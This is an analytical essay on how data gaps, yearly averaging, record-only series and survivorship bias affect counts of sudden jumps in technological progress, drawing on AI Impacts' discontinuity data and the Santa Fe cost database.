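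The table is even less informative about cost. It has no separate row for value proxies, which AI Impacts put among the eight remaining trends along with measures of whole industries and of society. All five jumps in that group appear to come from the number of books produced in Western Europe, which is a quantity and not a cost. The cost measures contribute no jumps, but two of the main ones could hardly have shown any, because the early price data for books are too ambiguous to establish a trend and there is no price trend at all for explosives. AI Impacts also picked its cases because they seemed likely to jump, so we can't tell from the breakdown how many jumps a collection of ordinary cost series has missed.

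A better test would compare cost and performance for the same technology over the same years, but only a few such pairs exist. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per person per day, and AI Impacts thinks it may also have been a moderate, but probably not large, jump in cost. The information technology series from Koh and Magee allow a cleaner comparison because each metric has one version with cost and one without. Nagy and colleagues found acceleration in both versions. That result concerns the shape of long trends rather than jumps, but the same pairs could be used to count jumps. For now, the examples show that measuring cost can hide a jump, but nobody knows how often this happens.

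### When cost is the better measure

Some of the omissions from a cost series may be justified. The price of a lumen-hour is a better guide to how quickly lighting changed daily life than the brightness of an argon flash. Cost also reflects every resource that goes into a product, so a designer can't improve it by maximizing one measure of performance at the expense of everything else.

Grace gives two reasons to expect smoother progress on measures that people care about. First, people take up a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, when it is only slightly better than the alternatives, so nothing should suddenly become a tremendous bargain. Second, people search hard for improvements in things they value, and there are usually many small ones to find. If either is right, smooth cost trends are a real feature of technology, not just a flaw in the data.

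Grace doubts that the first reason explains nuclear weapons. Shortly before the bomb was developed, even physicists generally thought it was impossible, so nobody had spent years rejecting it as slightly too expensive. Once governments took the possibility seriously, they considered the bomb worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* also notes that the United States tried to build them practically as soon as it realized it could.

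A cost series is the right choice for estimating how suddenly a technology might become affordable enough to spread through an economy. To estimate how suddenly a rich and determined buyer might gain a new capability, a researcher needs to count jumps in performance, including those that were very expensive at first. The atomic bomb mattered in 1945 because one plane could destroy a city, and a government at war was willing to pay well above the price of TNT for each ton of explosive yield.

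## Handling gaps, yearly averages and record series

The formula for jump size compares two successive observations, so the result depends partly on their timing. The 2013 version of the Santa Fe data has no missing years, but many of its values are yearly averages. Performance data are usually less regular. Some series have gaps of decades or centuries, and many include only record-setting values. Yearly averages, gaps and record-only series can all create false jumps or hide real ones.

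### Long gaps between observations

Suppose a technology improves at an average rate g on the log scale, with yearly noise K. Over a gap of Δt years it should improve by gΔt, but the random shocks of those years also add up. If they are independent, their total has a standard deviation of K√Δt. Dividing the observed progress by g and subtracting the elapsed years removes the expected progress but leaves the shocks. Noise alone therefore gives the jump size a standard deviation, in years, of

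K√Δt / g

The table applies this to a technology with K = 0.15 and g = 0.10, the values Farmer and Lafond estimate for photovoltaics. It assumes normally distributed shocks.

| Years between observations | Standard deviation of jump size in years | Chance that a point passes the ten-year threshold | Expected false jumps per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Practically zero | 0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
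| 10 | 4.7 | 1.8% | 0.18 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 9% | 0.36 |
| 50 | 10.6 | 17% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25% | 0.25 |

If a technology's progress is never unusual, someone who observes it every year for a century will almost certainly find no jumps, but someone who observes it every 25 or 50 years will find about one jump for every three such technologies. Pooling the two kinds of series would make jumps look more common where observations are less frequent.

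The table assumes that the researcher knows the true trend. In practice the trend is an estimate, and its error grows in importance with the length of the gap. According to Farmer and Lafond's formula, a forecast made Δt years ahead from a trend measured over m years has an error variance of

K²(Δt + Δt²/m)

The second term comes from uncertainty in the trend. With 50 years of history before a 50-year gap, the standard deviation of the jump size rises from 10.6 to about 15 years, and the chance of a false jump rises from 17% to about 25%. Finding more data points within the same 50 years wouldn't help much, because the average rate depends only on the first and last values.

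Noise produces more false jumps in technologies that improve slowly. The volatility of primary aluminum is four times its drift, so noise over a 50-year gap gives the jump size a standard deviation of 28 years. More than a third of points after such a gap would pass the ten-year threshold by chance, but only about one in 5,000 would pass the 100-year threshold. Noise over long gaps therefore mostly produces false jumps of moderate size.

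Long gaps can produce large jumps in another way, by turning a gradual change of pace into what looks like a single event. If r is the average rate of progress during the gap, the jump size is

D = Δt × (r/g − 1)

When progress doubles in speed, yearly observations each show a jump of one year, too small to notice, but two observations a century apart show a jump of 100 years, which counts as large. AI Impacts' series on Western European book production seems to contain several jumps of this kind. Between its data points for the years 800 and 900, output rose from about 44,000 to 202,000 books per century. This growth of 1.5% a year on the log scale was 2.6 times the earlier rate, which produces a jump of 162 years. If growth was steady over that century, yearly data would have shown no jump larger than about 1.6 years.

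### The delays before AI Impacts' jumps

AI Impacts recorded the number of years between each jump and the previous data point. About half of its 88 jumps came within six years, which left little time for noise to build up or for gradual progress to go unseen. Twenty came after at least 20 years. These include all five jumps in book production, where the data points are 50 or 100 years apart, and the Chakzam Bridge of 1430, which came 53 years after the previous record. The bridge raised the longest known span from 236 to 449 feet, equal to more than 2,000 years of progress on a linear trend.

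AI Impacts applies a robustness test that discounts departures from sparse or noisy trends, and this removes most of these cases. It rejected the Chakzam Bridge because the data are old and sparse and nobody knows what other bridges existed. It also rejected the Washington Monument, which was only 9 meters taller than the previous record holder and came after 573 years without a new record. The earlier linear trend was so slow that 9 meters equaled 679 years of progress, which left a jump of 106 years after subtracting the 573-year wait.

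Of the 20 jumps with long delays, only three count as robust, compared with 17 of the other 68. All three are the Pyramid of Djoser, counted once for each of three measures of height. The pyramid was 62.5 meters tall, and the previous data point, from 1,350 years earlier, was a structure 13 meters tall. The increase equals 9,860 years of progress at the earlier exponential rate, so subtracting the delay leaves a jump of 8,510 years. The pyramid may well have been a sudden advance, but these data can't establish that, because steady growth of 0.12% a year would also connect the two heights.

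AI Impacts also seems inconsistent in how it treats the pyramid. It writes in its notes that the pyramid does not look like a clear jump, because the data are old and sparse, yet it counts the pyramid among the large robust jumps in its totals. Without the pyramid, the number of large robust jumps falls from 14 to 11, and the number of events that produced them falls from ten to nine. The share of trends with a large robust jump falls from 32% to 24%, because the three height trends have no other qualifying jump.

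The other nine events are much better supported. Each came no more than about 12 years after the previous data point, and the yttrium-based superconductor of 1987 came just one year after. This is partly because AI Impacts looked hardest for data from just before an apparent jump, and put less effort into periods between two known records when little had changed overall. That was sensible, since a gap distorts the results most when it falls immediately before a jump.

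### Stalls followed by sudden progress

Gaps can also hide abrupt progress. Suppose a metric improves by 0.05 a year on the log scale for 40 years and then stops for 20. In the following year it makes 21 years' worth of progress, so performance nearly triples. A researcher who has only the values from just before the stall and just after the jump calculates 21 years of progress in 21 years, and so measures a jump of zero.

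With yearly observations, the same event is a jump of 20 years, because only one year has passed since the last data point. Including the stall in the earlier trend lowers the rate to 0.033 a year and increases the jump to about 30 years. The same history can therefore produce no jump, a 20-year jump or a jump of about 30 years.

Subtracting the whole delay makes sense for measuring whether a technology got ahead of its long-term trend, as AI Impacts set out to do, but it is misleading about how much warning people had. After 20 years without progress, few would have expected performance to triple in the next year. To show how sudden a change was, it helps to report the largest improvement within a fixed period, such as one or five years, alongside the jump size. That figure often can't be calculated from sparse data, in which case the speed of the change is unknown.

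### How yearly averages split a jump

Farmer and Lafond note that their yearly values are often averages of the costs observed during the year. Averaging can make a sudden fall look much more gradual. If a cost falls when a fraction f of the year has passed, the lower cost applies for only the remaining 1 − f. On the log scale, that year's average shows a share 1 − f of the fall, and the next year's average shows the rest. For example, if a cost falls at the end of March, three-quarters of the fall appears in that year and a quarter in the next.

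For example, a product's cost might normally fall by 0.05 a year on the log scale, and a new process might cut it by an extra 0.80 halfway through one year. If the compiler records the cost at the end of each year, the log change is −0.85 and the jump size is 16 years. If the compiler records yearly averages, there are two changes of −0.45, and each is a jump of eight years, which is below the ten-year threshold.

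In the worst case, averaging can hide any jump of less than 20 years and make a large jump of up to 200 years look moderate. The typical loss is smaller. If the fall is equally likely at any time of year, the larger of the two recorded changes averages three-quarters of the true change.

These figures are exact if the compiler averages the logarithms of prices. If the compiler averages the prices themselves, the split is less even, because the high prices early in the year dominate the average. For example, if a price drops from $100 to $10 at midyear, the averages for the year before, that year and the year after are $100, $55 and $10. The drop from $55 to $10 is about three-quarters of the total on the log scale. With smaller falls, the two methods give nearly the same result.

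A simple remedy is to add two neighboring log changes and subtract two years instead of one. In the example above, the two changes add up to 0.90, or 18 years of progress, and subtracting two leaves the full jump of 16 years. This method adds noise, since each window now contains two years of shocks. Overlapping windows must not count the same fall twice.

### Averaging and autocorrelation

Averaging also splits ordinary shocks across two years, which makes successive yearly changes resemble each other (positive autocorrelation). *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) calculates how strong this effect is when the underlying values follow a random walk with independent shocks.

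The result follows from the shares f and 1 − f. Each yearly change in the averages combines two sets of shocks: those of the previous year, with weight f, and those of the current year, with weight 1 − f. If shocks arrive evenly through the year, then:

- the variance of a recorded change is the average of f² plus the average of (1 − f)², or 2/3 of the variance of a true yearly change;
- the covariance of two successive changes is the average of f(1 − f), or 1/6 of that variance, because the two changes share one year of shocks;
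- the autocorrelation is 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4.

These figures are the limit for continuous averaging. For an average of n equally spaced values per year, the autocorrelation is (n² − 1) / (2(2n² + 1)). *IMA(1,1) as a new benchmark for forecast evaluation* (Franses, 2019) restates this result, which is originally Working's. With monthly prices the autocorrelation is 0.247, which is close enough to the limit in practice. Changes more than one year apart remain uncorrelated.

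Averaging also reduces the measured volatility of a series, by almost 20% as calculated in *Cross- and Auto-Correlation Effects Arising From Averaging* (Hallerbach, 2000). If a cost series of yearly averages has a volatility of 0.12, the volatility from one year-end to the next is therefore about 0.15. Comparing a jump with the volatility of the averaged data makes the jump look more surprising than it should, unless averaging has shrunk the jump as well.

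These calculations assume that prices follow a random walk, but the effect also appears in real data. Hallerbach found the formulas to be suitable approximations for US interest rates. Ahmad and Paya (2020) found that the autocorrelations of exchange rates over different periods were consistent with the theory.

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to use prices from a fixed date, such as the last day of each year. Watkins recommends this in *The Effect of Averaging Variables Which Are the Cumulative Sum* because averages weight shocks unevenly. In an average of 12 monthly values, a shock in January has 12 times the weight of one in December. However, a price from a single date fully reflects any temporary disturbance, such as a brief shortage or price war.

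### How much of the Santa Fe autocorrelation comes from averaging

Farmer and Lafond found positive autocorrelation in the technology data and cited Working's result as one possible reason for it. They model each yearly change as

μ + v(this year) + θ × v(last year)

where v is a random shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. Franses points out that averaging a random walk produces a model of exactly this form. The parameter θ is not itself the autocorrelation, which equals θ / (1 + θ²).

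Most of the individual series are too short to give a reliable θ, so Farmer and Lafond estimated a single value for all of them in two ways. First, they averaged the estimates from the individual series, giving more weight to series that allowed more forecasts and excluding those with implausible estimates near 1 or −1. Second, they simulated data with various values of θ and chose the value whose forecast errors best matched the real ones.

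| Source | θ | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging alone, with monthly prices | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Farmer and Lafond, weighted average of estimates | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Farmer and Lafond, matched to forecast errors | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Averaging alone could account for almost all of the lower estimate of θ (0.25) but only a little more than half of the higher one (0.63). The higher estimate fits the forecasts much better. Farmer and Lafond accept 0.63 in their tests, reject 0.25, and reject zero even more strongly. Something besides averaging therefore seems to make the forecast errors larger. Some shocks may take more than a year to play out, or trends may sometimes change, since Farmer and Lafond see several such breaks in the data. A larger θ produces larger forecast errors, so the value matched to the forecasts may also reflect causes of error unrelated to autocorrelation.

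The estimates for individual series are inconclusive. Among the 45 improving series with plausible estimates, 35 have a positive θ, and the simple mean is 0.27, almost exactly the value expected from averaging. But the estimates vary widely, and not every series consists of averages. DNA sequencing has an estimate of 0.26 even though each of its values comes from a single month, though with only 12 yearly changes, that could easily be chance.

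Autocorrelation makes false jumps across long gaps more likely, because shocks that tend to continue in the same direction add up faster than independent ones. In the photovoltaics example, θ = 0.63 raises the standard deviation of jump size over a 50-year gap from 10.6 to 14.6 years, and the chance of a false ten-year jump from 17% to about 25%, even if the researcher knows the true trend.

Yearly averaging can also affect the choice of trend. One sudden fall may appear in the averages as two surprising points in a row, which would count as the start of a faster trend under AI Impacts' rule. The series will then seem to lag behind its new trend as soon as progress returns to normal.

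Statistically removing the autocorrelation does not restore the jump. Hallerbach's filter for monthly averages subtracts about 27% of the previous change from the current one, with smaller corrections for earlier changes. If averaging has split a fall into two equal halves, the filter leaves the first half unchanged and reduces the second from 50% to about 37% of the total fall. The filter suits studies of unpredictable changes in interest rates, but adding the two halves together is better for finding jumps.

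### Series that keep only records

Nagy and colleagues used record series for information technology because the available data were incomplete. Finding the record performance of computers in 1950 requires only that the best machine be in the data, whereas estimating the average would require figures for many machines.

The best known performance stays constant between records, so a graph of a record series looks like a staircase even if engineers were improving ordinary products all the time. For example, a new device may have come closer to the record than its predecessors without breaking it.

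Researchers should not fill the years between records with the previous value and treat the result as a yearly series. If a technology improves in equal steps every T years, data containing only the records show no jumps. Filling in the flat years places an observation with the previous record's value one year before each new record, so each record becomes a jump of T − 1 years. For the incandescent lamps that Sood and colleagues studied, this would turn an ordinary improvement into a jump of about 19 years.

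Missing records can produce errors in both directions. As long as the earlier rate stays the same, the jump across two intervals is the sum of the jumps across each. Suppose two successive records each come four years after the previous one and represent ten years of progress. Each is a jump of six years, which is below the threshold. If the first is missing, the second appears to deliver 20 years of progress in eight years, a jump of 12 years.

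A missing record can also hide a jump. Suppose one record adds 15 years of progress in two years, a jump of 13 years, and the next adds seven years of progress in 20 years. If the first record is missing, the data show 22 years of progress in 22 years and no jump. False jumps are probably more common than hidden ones, because people are more likely to remember a spectacular record than the modest one it replaced. The Chakzam Bridge's jump may look larger than it was because earlier bridges have been forgotten. For this reason, AI Impacts excludes points as possible jumps when it expects that earlier data are missing, though it may still use them to establish a trend.

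False records are harder to detect than wrong prices, because a price error usually reverses the following year. An exaggerated record stays in place until something beats it, and until then it keeps lower, genuine records out of the series. The series then shows a jump followed by a stall, as it can after a real breakthrough. Nagy and colleagues left out a 2001 AlphaServer supercomputer after Magee confirmed that its figures in the original data were wrong.

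When a date or value is uncertain, AI Impacts chooses the cautious option. It assigns an advance known only to have happened between 2010 and 2015 to 2015, and it uses 10 for a value between 10 and 12. Both choices make that jump smaller, but they can make the next one larger. If the rate is unchanged, dating a record five years too late subtracts five years from its own jump and adds five to the next. This hardly affects a jump of several centuries, but it can move an eight-year jump above the ten-year threshold.

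Sometimes a researcher can limit the effect of missing records by reasoning from a related series. AI Impacts had no long series for the size of the world's largest ship, but it did have one for the Royal Navy. The world record can't be below the navy's, and the two were equal shortly before the *Great Eastern*, when the largest ship in the world was a navy ship. The world record therefore can't have grown faster than the navy's over the period. At the navy's growth rate, the *Great Eastern* was a jump of just over 400 years on an exponential trend. A slower true rate would make the jump larger, so missing merchant ships from earlier centuries can't account for it.

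### The fall in DNA sequencing costs in 2007 and 2008

The cost of DNA sequencing fell extremely fast in 2007 and 2008, and the apparent size of the fall depends heavily on which dates a researcher uses. Data from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) cover an older method, Sanger sequencing, through October 2007 and a newer generation of machines from January 2008.

The full series has a value about every three months during this period. A human-sized genome cost about $7.15 million in October 2007, $3.06 million in January 2008, $1.35 million in April, $0.75 million in July and $0.34 million in October. The cost fell by roughly half every three months rather than in a single step. The first drop coincides with the change of machines, but almost three-quarters of the year's fall, on the log scale, came afterward.

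Farmer and Lafond used the September value for 2001 and 2002 and the October value for later years, according to the notes to the Our World in Data copy. Their version therefore combines the four quarterly drops into one 21-fold fall between 2007 and 2008. The following table shows how other choices would have changed the two largest yearly falls. It uses dollars not adjusted for inflation and measures every jump against the average rate from September 2001 to October 2007, which was 0.43 a year on the log scale.

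| Value used for each year | Fall from 2007 to 2008 | Jump size in years | Fall from 2008 to 2009 | Jump size in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 21-fold | 6.1 | 4.9-fold | 2.7 |
| January | 3.1-fold | 1.6 | 13-fold | 5.1 |
| Average of the four quarterly values | 6.3-fold | 3.3 | 9.7-fold | 4.3 |

The fall looks most abrupt in the October values because the steep decline began just after October 2007. With January values or yearly averages, the largest fall comes a year later and is much smaller. In the full series, the four quarterly drops in the year to October 2008 are jumps of 1.1 to 1.7 years each, which add up to the 6.1-year jump in the October version.

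None of these versions contains a moderate jump, because sequencing was already improving so quickly. But the 21-fold fall in 2008 was enormous relative to the noise. The six yearly changes before it have a volatility of about 0.18, and the 2008 change exceeded their average by more than 14 times that amount. Six changes are too few to estimate volatility well, but the fall would be unusual under any reasonable estimate. Farmer and Lafond report a volatility of 0.83 for the whole series, which would drop to about 0.47 without the 2008 change.

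## Finding the technologies and periods that are missing

Missing values inside a series are easy to see, but a database has no blank entries for technologies that were never included, or for the years before a series starts and after it ends. These omissions can cause survivorship bias, distortion that arises when only technologies that succeeded or lasted have data.

Researchers can measure survivorship bias in mutual funds because records of closed funds still exist. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) reviews research showing that leaving out closed funds overstates average returns by 1% to 2% a year. Including them also removes most of the apparent tendency of good funds to keep doing well, so survivorship bias can make a group look more consistent as well as more successful.

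No similar archive of failed technologies seems to exist, so a researcher has to work out how each step at which technologies or years drop out affects the count of jumps. The table lists these steps for the Santa Fe data in the order they occur.

| Step | What drops out | Likely effect on jump frequency | Likely effect on jump size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the market and being measured | Failed and unmeasured technologies | Raises it, if the series includes the jumps that led to success | Lowers it |
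| Start of the data | Research and early production | Lowers it | Unclear |
| Entry rules | Redefined, one-off and short-lived products | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Significance test | Flat and volatile series | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| End of the data | Later years | Lowers it, if a replacement ended the series | Unclear |

### Technologies that fail or go unmeasured

A technology can enter a cost database only if someone sold it and someone recorded the price, so the database can be biased even if every price in it is correct. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) describes a similar problem with public investments. If governments go ahead only with projects that have favorable estimates, the completed projects will tend to be those whose estimates were too optimistic, even if every estimate was honest.

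Suppose that 2 of 100 new technologies make a jump and that both reach the market, while only a fifth of the other 98 do. A database of marketed technologies then contains about 22 series, of which 9% have a jump, although the true share is 2%. The database exaggerates the share only if its data include the jumps. If a jump happened in a laboratory before the first sale, the database omits it, even though it made the technology successful.

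Failed technologies probably improved slowly, since faster improvement would have given them a better chance of succeeding. Leaving them out makes typical progress look faster. Jumps are measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, so the same proportional improvement then counts for fewer years.

The Santa Fe compilers took many of their series from published experience curves, which adds another layer of selection. Direct statements about survivorship seem to be rare in that literature. *Learning by Doing*, an undated web page from Urban Cruise Ship, does say that high learning rates are more likely to be published than low ones. A learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. The claim is plausible, but the page is a weak source for it.

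There is better evidence that some kinds of technology suit experience curves and others don't. Samadi's *The experience curve theory and its application* (2018) reviews studies of electricity generation and finds that the curves work well for small, modular technologies but poorly for large, complex ones. For example, the price of solar modules fell by 22% with each doubling from 1975 to 2015, and the curve explains 93% of the variation in price. For American wind projects, the learning rate is 6% and the curve explains only 33%. If researchers prefer to publish clean curves, a database that relies on them will contain too many technologies like solar panels and too few like nuclear reactors.

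If researchers recorded technologies while they were still emerging, they would also have data on the ones that later fail, which would reduce this bias. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) covers one candidate, water electrolysis, which splits water into hydrogen and oxygen.

Some successful technologies also go unmeasured. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* notes that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured performance in software and clinical medicine over long periods. Both fields are large, so even a complete collection of the existing series would leave out much of modern technology.

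### Progress before the first recorded price

Most cost series begin with commercial production, but a technology can improve a great deal before then. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Funk and Magee that found significant improvement in technologies with little production experience. This progress comes from research and development and leaves no record of market prices.

The photovoltaics series that Farmer and Lafond used starts in 1980, so it misses more than half of the progress in solar modules, whose price fell 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. That fall is 7.75 on the log scale, and at 0.10 a year, the 33 years from 1980 account for only 3.3 of it. The remaining 4.45 is a roughly 85-fold fall in the 24 years before the series begins. It averages almost 0.19 a year, nearly twice the later rate. However, the 1956 price describes a product with almost no market, since the first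 practical use of solar cells was on a satellite in 1958. With only the two end points, nobody can tell whether the price fell steadily or in a few sudden drops.

Lafond and colleagues also had to deal with missing early years, because an experience curve needs a figure for everything produced so far. They assumed that production had always grown at its average recorded rate, which gives

earlier cumulative production = first recorded year's production / yearly growth rate

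By this formula, total production before the data begin was only about 1.3 times the first recorded year's output for transistors, but 11 times for primary aluminum. This suggests that the transistor series starts early in the product's life and the aluminum series starts late. The formula estimates the missing production but not the missing prices, so it can't reveal a jump that happened before the data begin.

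Hidden early progress can instead create a jump in a series that tracks the best product on sale, whatever its type. Suppose the best lamp on sale improves by 0.05 a year on the log scale. A laboratory lamp matches it, then improves by 0.30 a year for three years before going on sale. The market series shows two ordinary years followed by a gain of 0.80, which is a jump of 15 years. A series that included the laboratory lamp would show three jumps of five years each, all below the ten-year threshold. A cost series covering only the new type of lamp would start when it went on sale and show no jump. Since most of the Santa Fe series cover a single product, their late start probably hides more jumps than it creates.

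### What the entry rules exclude

Nagy and colleagues required each technology in their 2013 data set to have an unchanged functional unit, production figures and ten unbroken years of data. Each requirement excludes certain kinds of technology.

The rule about units excludes technologies when they change most. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. Its example is Ford, whose later models performed better and cost more. If a compiler treats all Ford models as the same unit, the series shows costs rising while the cars improved. If the compiler ends the series when the model changes, as the rule implies, the data omit the improvement.

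The requirement for production figures favors mass-produced goods. A pyramid or a transatlantic telegraph cable has no yearly output, so this rule alone would exclude several of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found. It also excludes DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 66 cost series.

The ten-year minimum excludes products that were quickly replaced by something better. A product with a 5% chance of being replaced each year has a 63% chance of lasting long enough to supply ten yearly values. If the yearly chance of replacement is 20%, that falls to 13%. A field with many jumps would probably have many short-lived products, and the rule removes most of them. Rapid replacement doesn't prove that a field has many jumps, though, since a steady stream of small improvements could also cause it.

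All three rules probably make jumps look rarer and smaller than they were. The rules affect Farmer and Lafond's 66 series less, because a series needed only cost data to be included, but most of the 66 still come from the same database.

### Series without significant improvement

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study technologies that were improving, so they tested each of the 66 series and dropped 13. The test divides the average yearly fall in cost by its standard error:

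t = −μ / (K / √n)

where μ is the drift, K the volatility and n the number of yearly changes. They kept a series only if a value of t this high had less than a 10% chance of occurring without any true improvement. That chance is the p-value. For a series of median length, with 14 yearly changes, t has to exceed 1.35.

| Series | Yearly values | Drift | Volatility | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
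| US milk | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Under 0.01 | Kept |
| Primary aluminum | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | Kept |
| US corn | 34 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.30 | Dropped |
| Onshore gas pipelines | 14 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.31 | Dropped |
| Motor gasoline | 23 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.47 | Dropped |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | 0.07 | 0.66 | Dropped |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 0.99 | Dropped |

The 13 dropped series include six of the ten energy series. Nuclear construction costs rose by an average of 0.13 a year, which adds up to roughly a 12-fold increase over the series. Anyone who saw only the four remaining energy series would think that energy technologies generally get cheaper.

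Milk and corn improved at about the same average rate, but only milk passed, mainly because the corn series is much more volatile. The next table shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes many series with 14 yearly changes, normally distributed shocks and a true drift of −0.03. The last column gives the size of the jump if the cost halves in one year and the researcher uses the average drift of the series that passed.

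| Volatility | Share of series kept | Average measured drift of those kept | Size of a one-year halving, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | −0.030 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 81% | −0.034 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 42% | −0.054 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 23% | −0.098 | 6 |

All these technologies improve at the same rate. The volatile ones pass only if their costs happened to fall further than usual, so those that pass seem to improve up to three times as fast as they really do. Overestimating the rate of improvement makes each jump look smaller.

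The test also works against jumps directly. Suppose a cost falls by a on the log scale in every ordinary year and by a + J in one exceptional year. The exceptional year is a jump of D = J/a years. The average yearly fall is a + J/n, and the one unusual year gives the series a volatility of J/√n, so the standard error is J/n. Dividing the average by the standard error gives

t = 1 + n/D

The larger the jump, the closer t gets to 1, which is too low to pass the test. If all of a technology's progress came in a single year, t would be exactly 1, and the series would fail even if the cost had dropped a thousandfold. Noise in the other years lowers t further. A series can therefore pass only if its largest jump is below a limit that depends on the length of the series.

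| Yearly changes in the series | Value that t must exceed | Upper limit on jump size, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.40 | 23 |
| 14 | 1.35 | 40 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 61 |
| 39 | 1.30 | 128 |

A series needs about 31 yearly changes to contain a 100-year jump and still pass the test, and only the six longest of the 53 improving series have that many. These limits apply to jumps measured against the average of all the other years, so a jump that followed an unusually slow period could be larger. Even so, the absence of large jumps in the other 47 series is very weak evidence that such jumps are rare, because a series with one would probably have failed the test.

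Restoring the 13 dropped series solves this problem, but jumps measured in years are unreliable for series whose costs barely fell or rose. For corn, ten years of extra progress is a fall of 0.20, only 1.2 times the volatility. Ordinary noise would produce such a fall in about 12% of years, or about four times in the whole series. The p-value for gasoline implies a drift of only about −0.0008, so a 5% fall in price would count as a jump of roughly 60 years. For crude oil and nuclear power, the formula for jump size doesn't work because their costs rose. The best approach is probably to search all 66 series for sudden falls, report the 13 separately, and measure each fall both in years and relative to its series' volatility.

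A recent data set has a filter that works in the opposite direction. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to track how the leading products improved in capabilities such as the clock speed of memory chips. Its larger sample included only capabilities with enough data and a change of at least 41% in one direction. Of 907 candidates, 185 (20%) failed the change requirement, the same share that Farmer and Lafond dropped.

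M'Hamdi and Jeong's rule would accept a capability that made all its progress in one year but reject one that barely changed. If the 185 rejected capabilities had no jumps, removing them raises jumps per capability by about a quarter. About a third of the candidates without enough data failed the rule, compared with 16% of the rest, which suggests that people keep better records of things that are improving.

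M'Hamdi and Jeong's main results come from a separate group of 29 hand-picked capabilities. They defined an advance as a gain of more than about 26% since the last usable year, and found that 78% of periods of advance lasted only one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the gain on average, though choosing windows this way makes a high figure more likely. The results still show that progress in electronics is often concentrated in single years, but a 26% advance would rarely be a ten-year jump in such a fast field.

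AI Impacts also looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its selection worked in the opposite direction from the significance test. Its rate of jumps could therefore differ greatly from a rate based on the 53 improving series, even if the underlying technologies jumped equally often.

### Years after the source stops

A series can end for reasons unrelated to the technology, as with the chemical series that stop because their source is a book from 1972. Such an ending leaves fewer years in which a jump could appear, but it doesn't bias the data toward years without jumps. The recorded rate is still a fair estimate for the period covered, though it may be a poor one for later decades, when raw material costs, regulations and demand could have been different.

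If a series ends because something better replaced the product, it may stop around the time of a jump in how well the same function was performed, so the missing years are not a random sample. To find these cases, a researcher can record why each series ended and look for data on whatever came next. If nobody recorded the reason, it's safer to treat the ending as possibly related to a jump.

Extending the old trend is a poor substitute for the missing data. A fitted trend is smooth, so the added years can never contain a jump. Its long-run level may also be wrong. In an Oxford thesis on forecasting technological change, especially in energy, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that standard methods of fitting S-curves tend to put the ceiling too low. Someone filling in a performance series with an S-curve could make the same mistake, and later progress would then look surprising only because the expected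 ceiling was too low.

### Removing half the technologies at random

Farmer and Lafond got similar results in 10,000 trials that each used a random 26 of the 53 series. But these trials can't reveal a bias that all the series share. Suppose that each measured rate is

measured rate = true rate + b + random error

where b is the same bias in every series. Averaging a random half of them changes the random error a little but leaves b exactly as it was. In the same way, weighing a random half of a class on a scale that reads two kilograms too high won't show that the scale is wrong. All 53 series passed the significance test, so every random half consists entirely of series that passed it.

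Nearly every random half also consists mostly of chemicals, which would make up half or less of the series in only about one of the 10,000 trials.

Removing series deliberately is more informative. A researcher could leave out all the chemicals, or all the series from one source, and see whether the jump rate changes. Adding back the 13 dropped series tests the effect of the significance filter. But none of these checks can show what technologies outside the database were like. That requires a source that doesn't depend on recorded prices.

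### Using patents to estimate what is missing

Patents cover many technologies for which nobody has a price or performance series, including some that never reached the market. Singh and colleagues used them to estimate how fast almost all patented technologies improve. They sorted about 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 domains by combining the American and international classification systems. These domains contain 97% of the patents.

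They then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Because citation habits differ between fields and periods, they compared each patent with its position in 1,000 randomly rearranged versions of the network and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1. In 30 domains with measured improvement rates, more central patents go with faster improvement. This gave them the formula

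k = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × c

where k is the yearly improvement rate on the log scale, X is the average centrality score of the domain's patents, and c is a correction for converting from logarithms. Raising X by 0.1 makes the estimated rate almost twice as high.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' estimates with the Santa Fe series. The median for all domains comes from the curve they fitted to their results. The last row uses 0.365, their estimated rate for integrated circuits, as the boundary for very fast improvement.

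| | All 1,757 patent domains | 50 largest patent domains | 53 improving Santa Fe series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median yearly rate | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Mean yearly rate | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Share faster than 0.365 a year | 11% | 38% | 8% |

The technologies in the Santa Fe database seem to improve more slowly than usual, even after Farmer and Lafond removed the ones without significant improvement. If survivorship were the main influence on the data, they should improve faster than usual. The most likely reason they are slower is that the database has so many chemicals and no software, while all 20 of the fastest patent domains involve software. Which types of technology the compilers happened to find therefore seems to affect the average rate more than the omission of failed technologies does.

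Performance collections may be biased the other way. Singh and colleagues write that the improvement rates of their 50 largest domains closely resemble the measured rates of 28 domains in earlier work by Magee's group. If so, the domains that people chose to measure improve about twice as fast as a typical domain. The comparison is only visual, and improvement rate is only weakly linked to domain size, since the number of patents in a domain explains about 2% of the variation in rates.

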